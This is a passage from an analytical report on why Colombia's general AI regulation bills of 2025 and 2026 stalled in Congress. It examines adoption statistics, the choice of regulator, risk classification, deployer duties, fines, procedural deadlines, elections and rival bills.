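A Microsoft study found that 66% of small and medium-sized Colombian companies use AI, more than twenty-seven times the association's figure. Among companies that were digital from the start, the share was 86%. Inversor Latam's *El 66% de las pymes colombianas ya utiliza herramientas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports the study but does not give its sample or method. Microsoft sells AI products and has an interest in showing that they are popular, just as the association had an interest in showing that the sector was fragile.

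The gap is probably too wide for ordinary survey error to explain. Duque's account suggests that the figures measure different kinds of use. The Fedesoft president says chat tools have spread to almost every part of the economy, and even the smallest businesses use them to write content or find customers, but far fewer companies have automated their processes. A survey that counts anyone with a chatbot will therefore give a higher figure than one that counts only automated processes. The 2.4% may cover only automated processes, but Lozano does not say where it comes from or what counts as use. Neither article attributes its figure to DANE, the national statistics office.

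Duque also said that practically all software companies now use AI, up from about 70% in Fedesoft's early polls. These figures cover only the sector most likely to adopt the technology, so they cannot settle the question for small companies in general.

Even if the 2.4% is correct, it is a weak reason to archive the bill. A company that does not use AI would have had no duties as a deployer, and one that uses a chatbot to write advertisements would have had few. The heavy duties would have fallen on companies that use AI for purposes such as choosing whom to hire, and none of these figures measures how many small companies do that. The association's better argument is that a company that has not yet adopted AI may decide against it if complying with the rules looks expensive.

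### MinCiencias as promoter and supervisor

No proposal had broader support in the working group than taking the role of National AI Authority away from MinCiencias. Two breakout groups made it, and several written comments repeated it. Participants objected that the ministry would be "judge and party", since it would both promote AI and decide how dangerous it was. They added that it lacked specialised staff, testing facilities and a dedicated budget, and that its approach could change with each government. The last concern was realistic, because a new government took office in August 2026, and the authority would have changed hands within two months if Congress had passed the bill that June. Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026) reported that AI regulation was on the new government's agenda.

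The July text had already reduced the conflict of interest by leaving fines and suspensions to other authorities. But the ministry's opinion on risk would have been binding, so it could still have placed a product in a low tier and spared the company most of its duties before any other authority looked at the case.

The rapporteurs, Flórez and Montaño, defended the choice in the December committee report, the Gaceta del Congreso's *Informe de ponencia positiva para primer debate* (2025). They wrote that Colombian institutions differ widely in their capacity to regulate, and that central technical guidance from MinCiencias would prevent sectors from making contradictory rules. This is a good argument for one authority, but an independent agency could provide the same consistency without also having to promote the industry.

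Participants proposed several designs for such an agency. One would have attached it to MinCiencias but given it technical, administrative and financial autonomy. The judiciary's digital transformation unit preferred a new body that would serve all three branches of the state. The breakout group on governance suggested that an existing superintendence supervise companies and a specialised body monitor the technology.

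A professor who submitted a detailed plan estimated that an agency would cost 14 billion pesos a year, or about 3.5 million dollars at 4,000 pesos to the dollar, and expected it to reach full capacity only in its third year. A new agency would therefore have removed the conflict of interest sooner than the shortage of experts. The plan also cited the failure of Canada's AI bill, AIDA, as evidence against putting a ministry in charge, but AIDA died in January 2025 without becoming law, so it cannot show how a ministry performs as a regulator.

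### Who decides what is high-risk

One participant in the working group thought that leaving MinCiencias to list the high-risk uses would create serious legal uncertainty, and proposed putting a closed list in the law itself. The submission's comparison with the committee report attributes this individual comment to the whole working group. The breakout group on risk had agreed on a closed list of prohibited practices rather than high-risk uses.

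Arias Rivera raises a constitutional concern about the similar article in the 2026 bill. A system's classification determines which duties apply and sometimes whether anyone may use it. Congress should therefore set clear criteria, and those affected should be able to challenge the result. The 2025 bill required public consultation, but a ministry does not have to follow the comments it receives.

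A professor from a public university argued against a closed list, telling the working group that risk changes over time and that a use that looks harmless can turn out to affect some groups severely. If Congress fixed the list in the law, it would need another law, with four more votes, to add a use it had forgotten. The EU's AI Act offers a compromise by listing high-risk uses in an annex that the European Commission can amend under criteria set in the Act. A bank can check whether its system is on the current list, though the list may change later.

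The December rapporteurs did not adopt either kind of closed list. They called the tiers "adaptive" and praised the bill for avoiding absolute prohibitions that could hold back science.

### What a deployer can answer for

Colombian organisations seldom build the large models behind their AI tools. The judiciary's digital transformation unit told the working group that these organisations connect to foreign models over the internet, train them further or link them to their own documents. A small company that does this has no access to the original training data or to the developer's internal tests. Arias Rivera concludes that it makes little sense to require such a company to guarantee an explanation of how the model works.

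The 2025 bill defined separate roles for developers, providers and deployers, which the Gaceta del Congreso report presents as a system of proportionate and shared responsibility. But article 2 called all of them "Responsables de IA" (those responsible for AI), and article 6 required only the deployer to write the impact assessment.

A deployer can supply some of the information that assessment required. An employer that uses software to sort job applications knows what the software is for, who checks the results and what happens when a candidate complains. It can also compare the software's choices with those of its own staff. But like the city that buys a foreign benefits system, it depends on the developer for information about the training data.

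Gutiérrez proposed letting the developer or provider carry out the assessment if the deployer agreed. Those who know the system would then do the work, but this depends on the contract, and a small Colombian company has little bargaining power with a large foreign supplier. A legal duty on providers to hand over the necessary information, like the one in the AI Act for high-risk systems, would be more reliable.

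The deployer also had to repeat the assessment after any substantial change, but a developer abroad can update a model without the deployer noticing. Gutiérrez suggested counting only changes that create new risks or make known ones more likely or more serious. That would give Asobancaria the definition it requested, but someone would still have to tell the deployer that the model had changed.

### Fines for large companies

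The breakout group on penalties wanted fines to depend on the offender's income, because the bill's cap of about one million dollars would mean little to a large technology company. An individual contributor proposed a cap combining a fixed amount with a percentage of turnover, as in the EU. The working group's summary lists the subject as still open.

A fixed cap can also be too high. A fine of one million dollars would close many small Colombian companies, although the authorities would have had to adjust each fine to the circumstances. The AI Act addresses both problems by applying the higher of its two limits to large companies and the lower to small ones.

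The rapporteurs kept the cap. In their report, they stressed guidance and correction before punishment. The threat of suspending or closing a system might have deterred large companies more than the fine. But it would have been less credible where a hospital or city depended on the system, because the authority would have had to interrupt a public service to punish the supplier.

### Ordinary or statutory law

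One member of the working group argued that the government had chosen the wrong procedure for part of its bill. The member said the rules on processing personal data with AI could alter the structure of Colombia's data protection system, a subject the Constitution reserves for a statutory law, and cited articles 152 and 153 of the Constitution and the Constitutional Court's ruling C-687 of 2002. The working group did not reach a common position on this.

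The bill's privacy principle required AI systems to respect the data protection rules already in force, so the sponsors could argue that they were applying those rules rather than changing them. The exceptions for critical-risk systems, which allowed research and pilots with a "legitimate purpose", are harder to defend in this way. A contributor from the judiciary doubted that such a purpose could justify interfering with the core of a fundamental right.

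The objection applied to only part of the bill. The articles on school courses, research funds and committees did not need a statutory law, and the sponsors could have filed the sensitive provisions separately. Congress would then have had to pass two bills, the statutory one within a single legislative year.

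## Why the bills stalled

Neither version of the government bill came to a vote. The first ran out of time within weeks, but the second had almost eleven months and was ready for debate for the last six.

### The government bill's timetable

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2025 | Ministries file Senate Bill 442 |
| 16 and 18 June 2025 | Rapporteurs date two committee reports |
| 20 June 2025 | Legislative year ends without a first debate |
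| 28 July 2025 | Ministries file the revised text as Senate Bill 043 |
| 2 September 2025 | Senate Sixth Committee names a rapporteur |
| 8 September 2025 | Request for a message of urgency |
| 18 November 2025 | House Sixth Committee names a rapporteur |
| 12 December 2025 | Gazette publishes the joint report |
| 20 June 2026 | Legislative year ends without a first debate |

The May version had 44 days to get a committee vote. Rapporteurs produced two reports in the Gaceta del Congreso, one dated 16 June and the other, *Informe de ponencia para primer debate* (2025), dated 18 June. The two reports may mean that the rapporteurs disagreed. After the second, the committee had two days left, which was too few because a vote requires publication and an announcement at an earlier session.

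The July version took 137 days to get from filing to a published report, mostly because the House committee was slow to choose its rapporteur. Congress's ordinary sessions for 2025 ended four days later. Another 190 days then passed until the deadline.

There is little sign of activity on the government bill in its final weeks. Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Boletín Informativo LexTIC, Edición No. 14* (2026) records no progress on it between 14 and 29 May. According to the minutes in the Gaceta del Congreso, the bill was not among the seventeen on the Senate committee's agenda for 2 June or the seven on its agenda for 9 June. It was also not among the 33 bills that the secretary announced on 9 June for later sessions. These lists do not rule out a joint session with the House committee, which would have had its own agenda, but Lozano writes that the bill lapsed without debate or vote.

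It is less clear whether President Gustavo Petro sent the message of urgency. Lozano says he did, while the December report in the Gaceta del Congreso records a request for one. The committees probably treated the request as valid, because the rapporteurs addressed their report to both Sixth Committees together, which is how Congress handles an urgent bill. If so, the thirty-day limit expired in October, before the House had a rapporteur, and nobody enforced it.

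Petro could also have taken the stronger step of insisting on urgency, which under article 163 of the Constitution gives a bill priority over all other business until the committee decides. He probably never did, since the committee could hardly have scheduled seventeen other bills on 2 June if he had.

Sources differ by a day on when the bill lapsed. Lozano and Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos* (2026) give 19 June, whereas El Universal's *Los proyectos de ley que el Senado debe aprobar* (2026) gives 20 June as the deadline for Senate bills. The 20th was a Saturday, so the earlier date may be the last working day. Semana reports that Congress archived the bill because the legislative year changed, so no committee had to reject it.

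### Deadlines and elections

Late filing is a good explanation for why the May version stalled, but not for almost any of the other bills. After passing committee, Senate Bill 130 of 2023, on AI and work, had thirteen months for its last three votes. Senate Bill 059 of 2023 had at least fifteen. The deadlines explain when these bills ended, but not why Congress left them waiting.

The 2026 elections are a more plausible explanation. Colombians elected a new Congress in March and voted for president on 31 May, with a run-off on 21 June, the day after the legislative year ended. When the Senate committee failed to reach a quorum on 2 June, its chair, Álex Flórez, said that several senators were in the regions because of the presidential election.

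The committees kept working. On 19 May, joint committees of the two chambers approved Senate Bill 312 of 2025, and a day later the Senate's Sixth Committee approved a bill on traffic cameras. On 9 June, eleven of that committee's thirteen senators voted to recognise a rice festival as cultural heritage, and ten voted for career guidance in sport.

Senate Bill 245 of 2025, which updates the school subject of technology and computing to include programming, data science and AI, is a closer comparison. Its number shows that its sponsors filed it after the government bill, in the same legislative year, yet it had passed all four debates by 6 August 2026, according to Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Boletín Informativo LexTIC, Edición No. 16* (2026).

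The campaign left the committees less time, and they chose to spend what remained on other matters. The campaign also cannot explain why the bills of 2023 and 2024 stalled, which lapsed in June 2024 or June 2025.

### Overlapping bills and missing senators

The government bill was supposed to end the duplication. Lozano and Revista Raya both describe it as a combination of more than thirteen initiatives. But MIRA and Centro Democrático kept their own text, Senate Bill 042, and filed it on 25 July 2025, three days before the ministries filed the government bill.

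Article 151 of Law 5 allows a committee's chair to send similar bills to the same rapporteur to be merged, as long as no report exists. On 2 September, the Senate committee instead named Pedro Flórez of Pacto Histórico as rapporteur for the government bill. A week later, according to the Gaceta del Congreso, it named two opposition senators for Bill 042, leaving each camp with its own bill. In June 2026, Conservative senator Soledad Tamayo regretted that the two bills could not be combined.

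Each side had its own bill, and so a reason to hold up the other's. Senator Gustavo Moreno said that MinTIC had told the committee not to advance Bill 042 because the ministry had its own bill. Senator Guido Echeverri called the science ministry's bill reductionist and was glad it had not gone through as the ministry intended.

Judging by the roll calls of 9 June, governing-coalition senators helped stop Bill 042. Ten senators voted on the articles of the sports bill, which came immediately before Bill 042. Four of them did not vote on Bill 042: Álex Flórez, Robert Daza and Sandra Jaimes of Pacto Histórico, and Sandra Ramírez of its ally Comunes. The other six voted in favour, which left the vote one short of a quorum. Echeverri immediately said that those who had left were from Pacto Histórico.

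Senator Esteban Quintero accused the government of calling colleagues away from the committee. He said advisers from both ministries had also persuaded senators to leave the plenary about a year earlier, when his own AI bill failed. The roll calls support his claim of a committee walkout, but they do not show that a ministry organised it. Quintero was an opposition politician speaking twelve days before the presidential run-off, and he attacked the coalition's candidate in the same speech.

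A lost quorum explains why Bill 042 stalled and, if Quintero is right, probably why Senate Bill 059 did too. There is no record that House Bill 200 of 2023, the disclosure bill (Senate 091 of 2023) or the government's own bill came up for a first vote, so a lost quorum does not explain why they stalled.

Members of the new Congress blame duplication. In 2026 they responded to the previous four years' scattered technology bills by launching a special committee on the digital agenda (*Comisión Accidental para la Agenda Digital*), open to both chambers and all parties. Senator María Lucía Villalba of Nuevo Liberalismo and Representative Daniel Briceño of Centro Democrático lead it. They want Congress to take a single position on AI, with rules that are proportionate to risk and do not automatically copy foreign models. The committee can bring sponsors together, but their bills must still pass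 the ordinary committees.

### The governing coalition's priorities

The ministries seem to have wanted the bill. They filed the revised text, signed by three ministers, eight days into the new legislative year, and the request for urgency followed six weeks later.

The coalition's members of Congress did much less for the government bill, even though they controlled the Senate committee's agenda. Álex Flórez chaired the committee and Ramírez was vice-chair. Pedro Flórez, a sponsor of the bill and its rapporteur, opened the session of 9 June. The opposition had set that day's agenda, using its right under Law 1909 of 2018, but the chair was responsible for the agenda of 2 June, which included Bill 042 and left out the government bill.

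By then the bill was getting almost no attention. Tamayo, a member of the committee that was supposed to debate it, told colleagues that the government had never refiled it, although it had been before the committee for more than ten months.

Low priority best explains the long wait after December, but this is an inference from the coalition leaders' inaction. The leaders may also have worried about keeping a quorum. Pacto Histórico and Comunes had five of the thirteen seats in the Senate committee, two short of a quorum, and the opposition could have walked out as it did on 9 June. The chair would then have gained little by scheduling the bill. Both explanations apply only to the government bill, since members' bills never depended on the coalition's leaders to promote them.

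### Legal doubts and industry

One member of the universities' working group argued that part of the bill needed a statutory law, but nothing suggests that the committees delayed the bill for that reason. Legal doubts might explain why the sponsors of House Statutory Bill 154 of 2024, which got as far as a public hearing, chose the harder statutory route, but they do not explain why the ordinary bills stalled.

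Industry opposition is better documented than its effect. A technology association asked Congress to archive the government bill, while the banking association wanted amendments. Congress did archive the bill, but Lozano, who reports the technology association's request, does not name any legislator who acted on it.

Industry lobbying may have made the government bill less attractive to senators, but Bill 042 is the best evidence against treating lobbying as the main reason the bills stalled. It was written to please the sector, with incentives and a council that had no power to inspect or punish. Senator Carlos Eduardo Guevara said that companies at a day-long hearing had supported further work on it. Like the government bill, it did not get through its first debate.

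### The impersonation law

Congress did pass one AI measure in 2025, Law 2502, which increases the penalty for impersonation with AI. The offence is taking another person's identity for gain or to cause harm, and it ordinarily carries a fine. A bill on this subject was already pending in March 2024. If that bill became Law 2502, even this small change took more than a year.

The law avoided most of the disputes over the general bills. It needed no definition of high-risk systems, no new regulator and no budget, because prosecutors and judges already enforce the Criminal Code. It also did not have to compete for time in the Sixth Committee, because bills on criminal law go to the First.

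One success is not enough to tell which of these differences mattered. A narrow scope did not ensure passage, since the 2023 disclosure bill had one main duty, no supervisor and no penalties, and still failed. Congress was willing to approve technology bills. Besides the school bill, a bill to promote the electronics and semiconductor industry passed its last debate before the legislative year ended in June 2026. None of the successful bills required Congress to decide who should supervise AI across the economy. That is probably part of the explanation, although Bill 042 left the same question largely unanswered and did not pass.

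### The bills of 2026

Within a month of the archiving, Congress again had at least three general AI bills, as Revista Raya noted.

The first, House Bill 025 of 2026, is the closest to the government's text. Its sponsors include Representatives Aída Quilcué, Alexandra Pineda and Alfredo Mondragón. Adolfo Gómez, a lawyer at Garrigues, told Semana that it largely repeats the previous bill's articles and adds some principles on the use of local knowledge and on free competition. The title omits the words "competitive and innovative", which the ministries added in July 2025, but the bill's aims still include economic growth and competitiveness.

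Senator John Amaya Rodríguez of the Green Alliance filed a rival, Senate Bill 065 of 2026. It would create a general framework for AI, from research and design to sale, use and supervision, based on principles such as human dignity, transparency and human oversight. MIRA filed Senate Bill 138, which has the same title as Bill 042. Lozano complains that neither House Bill 025 nor Amaya's bill deals with who will lose their job to AI. Quintero and others from Centro Democrático address work separately in Senate Bill 125, which they say is meant to protect job stability.

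The sponsors Amaya, Quintero and Guevara all sit on the new Senate Sixth Committee, together with Pedro Flórez. Pacto Histórico has only three of that committee's thirteen seats, and six of the twenty on the House committee, which will handle Bill 025 first. The bill will therefore need support from other parties in both committees.

The refiled bill may not get much help from the new president, Abelardo de la Espriella. Lorenzo Villegas-Carrasquilla, a private lawyer at the firm Serrano Martínez, expects the government not to support the bill as it stands, because such rules could harm the sector. His is the only prediction about the government's attitude that Semana reports.

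On 6 August House Bill 025 was awaiting its rapporteurs, and the Senate had not yet sent its three bills to a committee. In early October Lozano still described House Bill 025 and Amaya's bill as pending. All four have until 20 June 2027 to pass their first debate.
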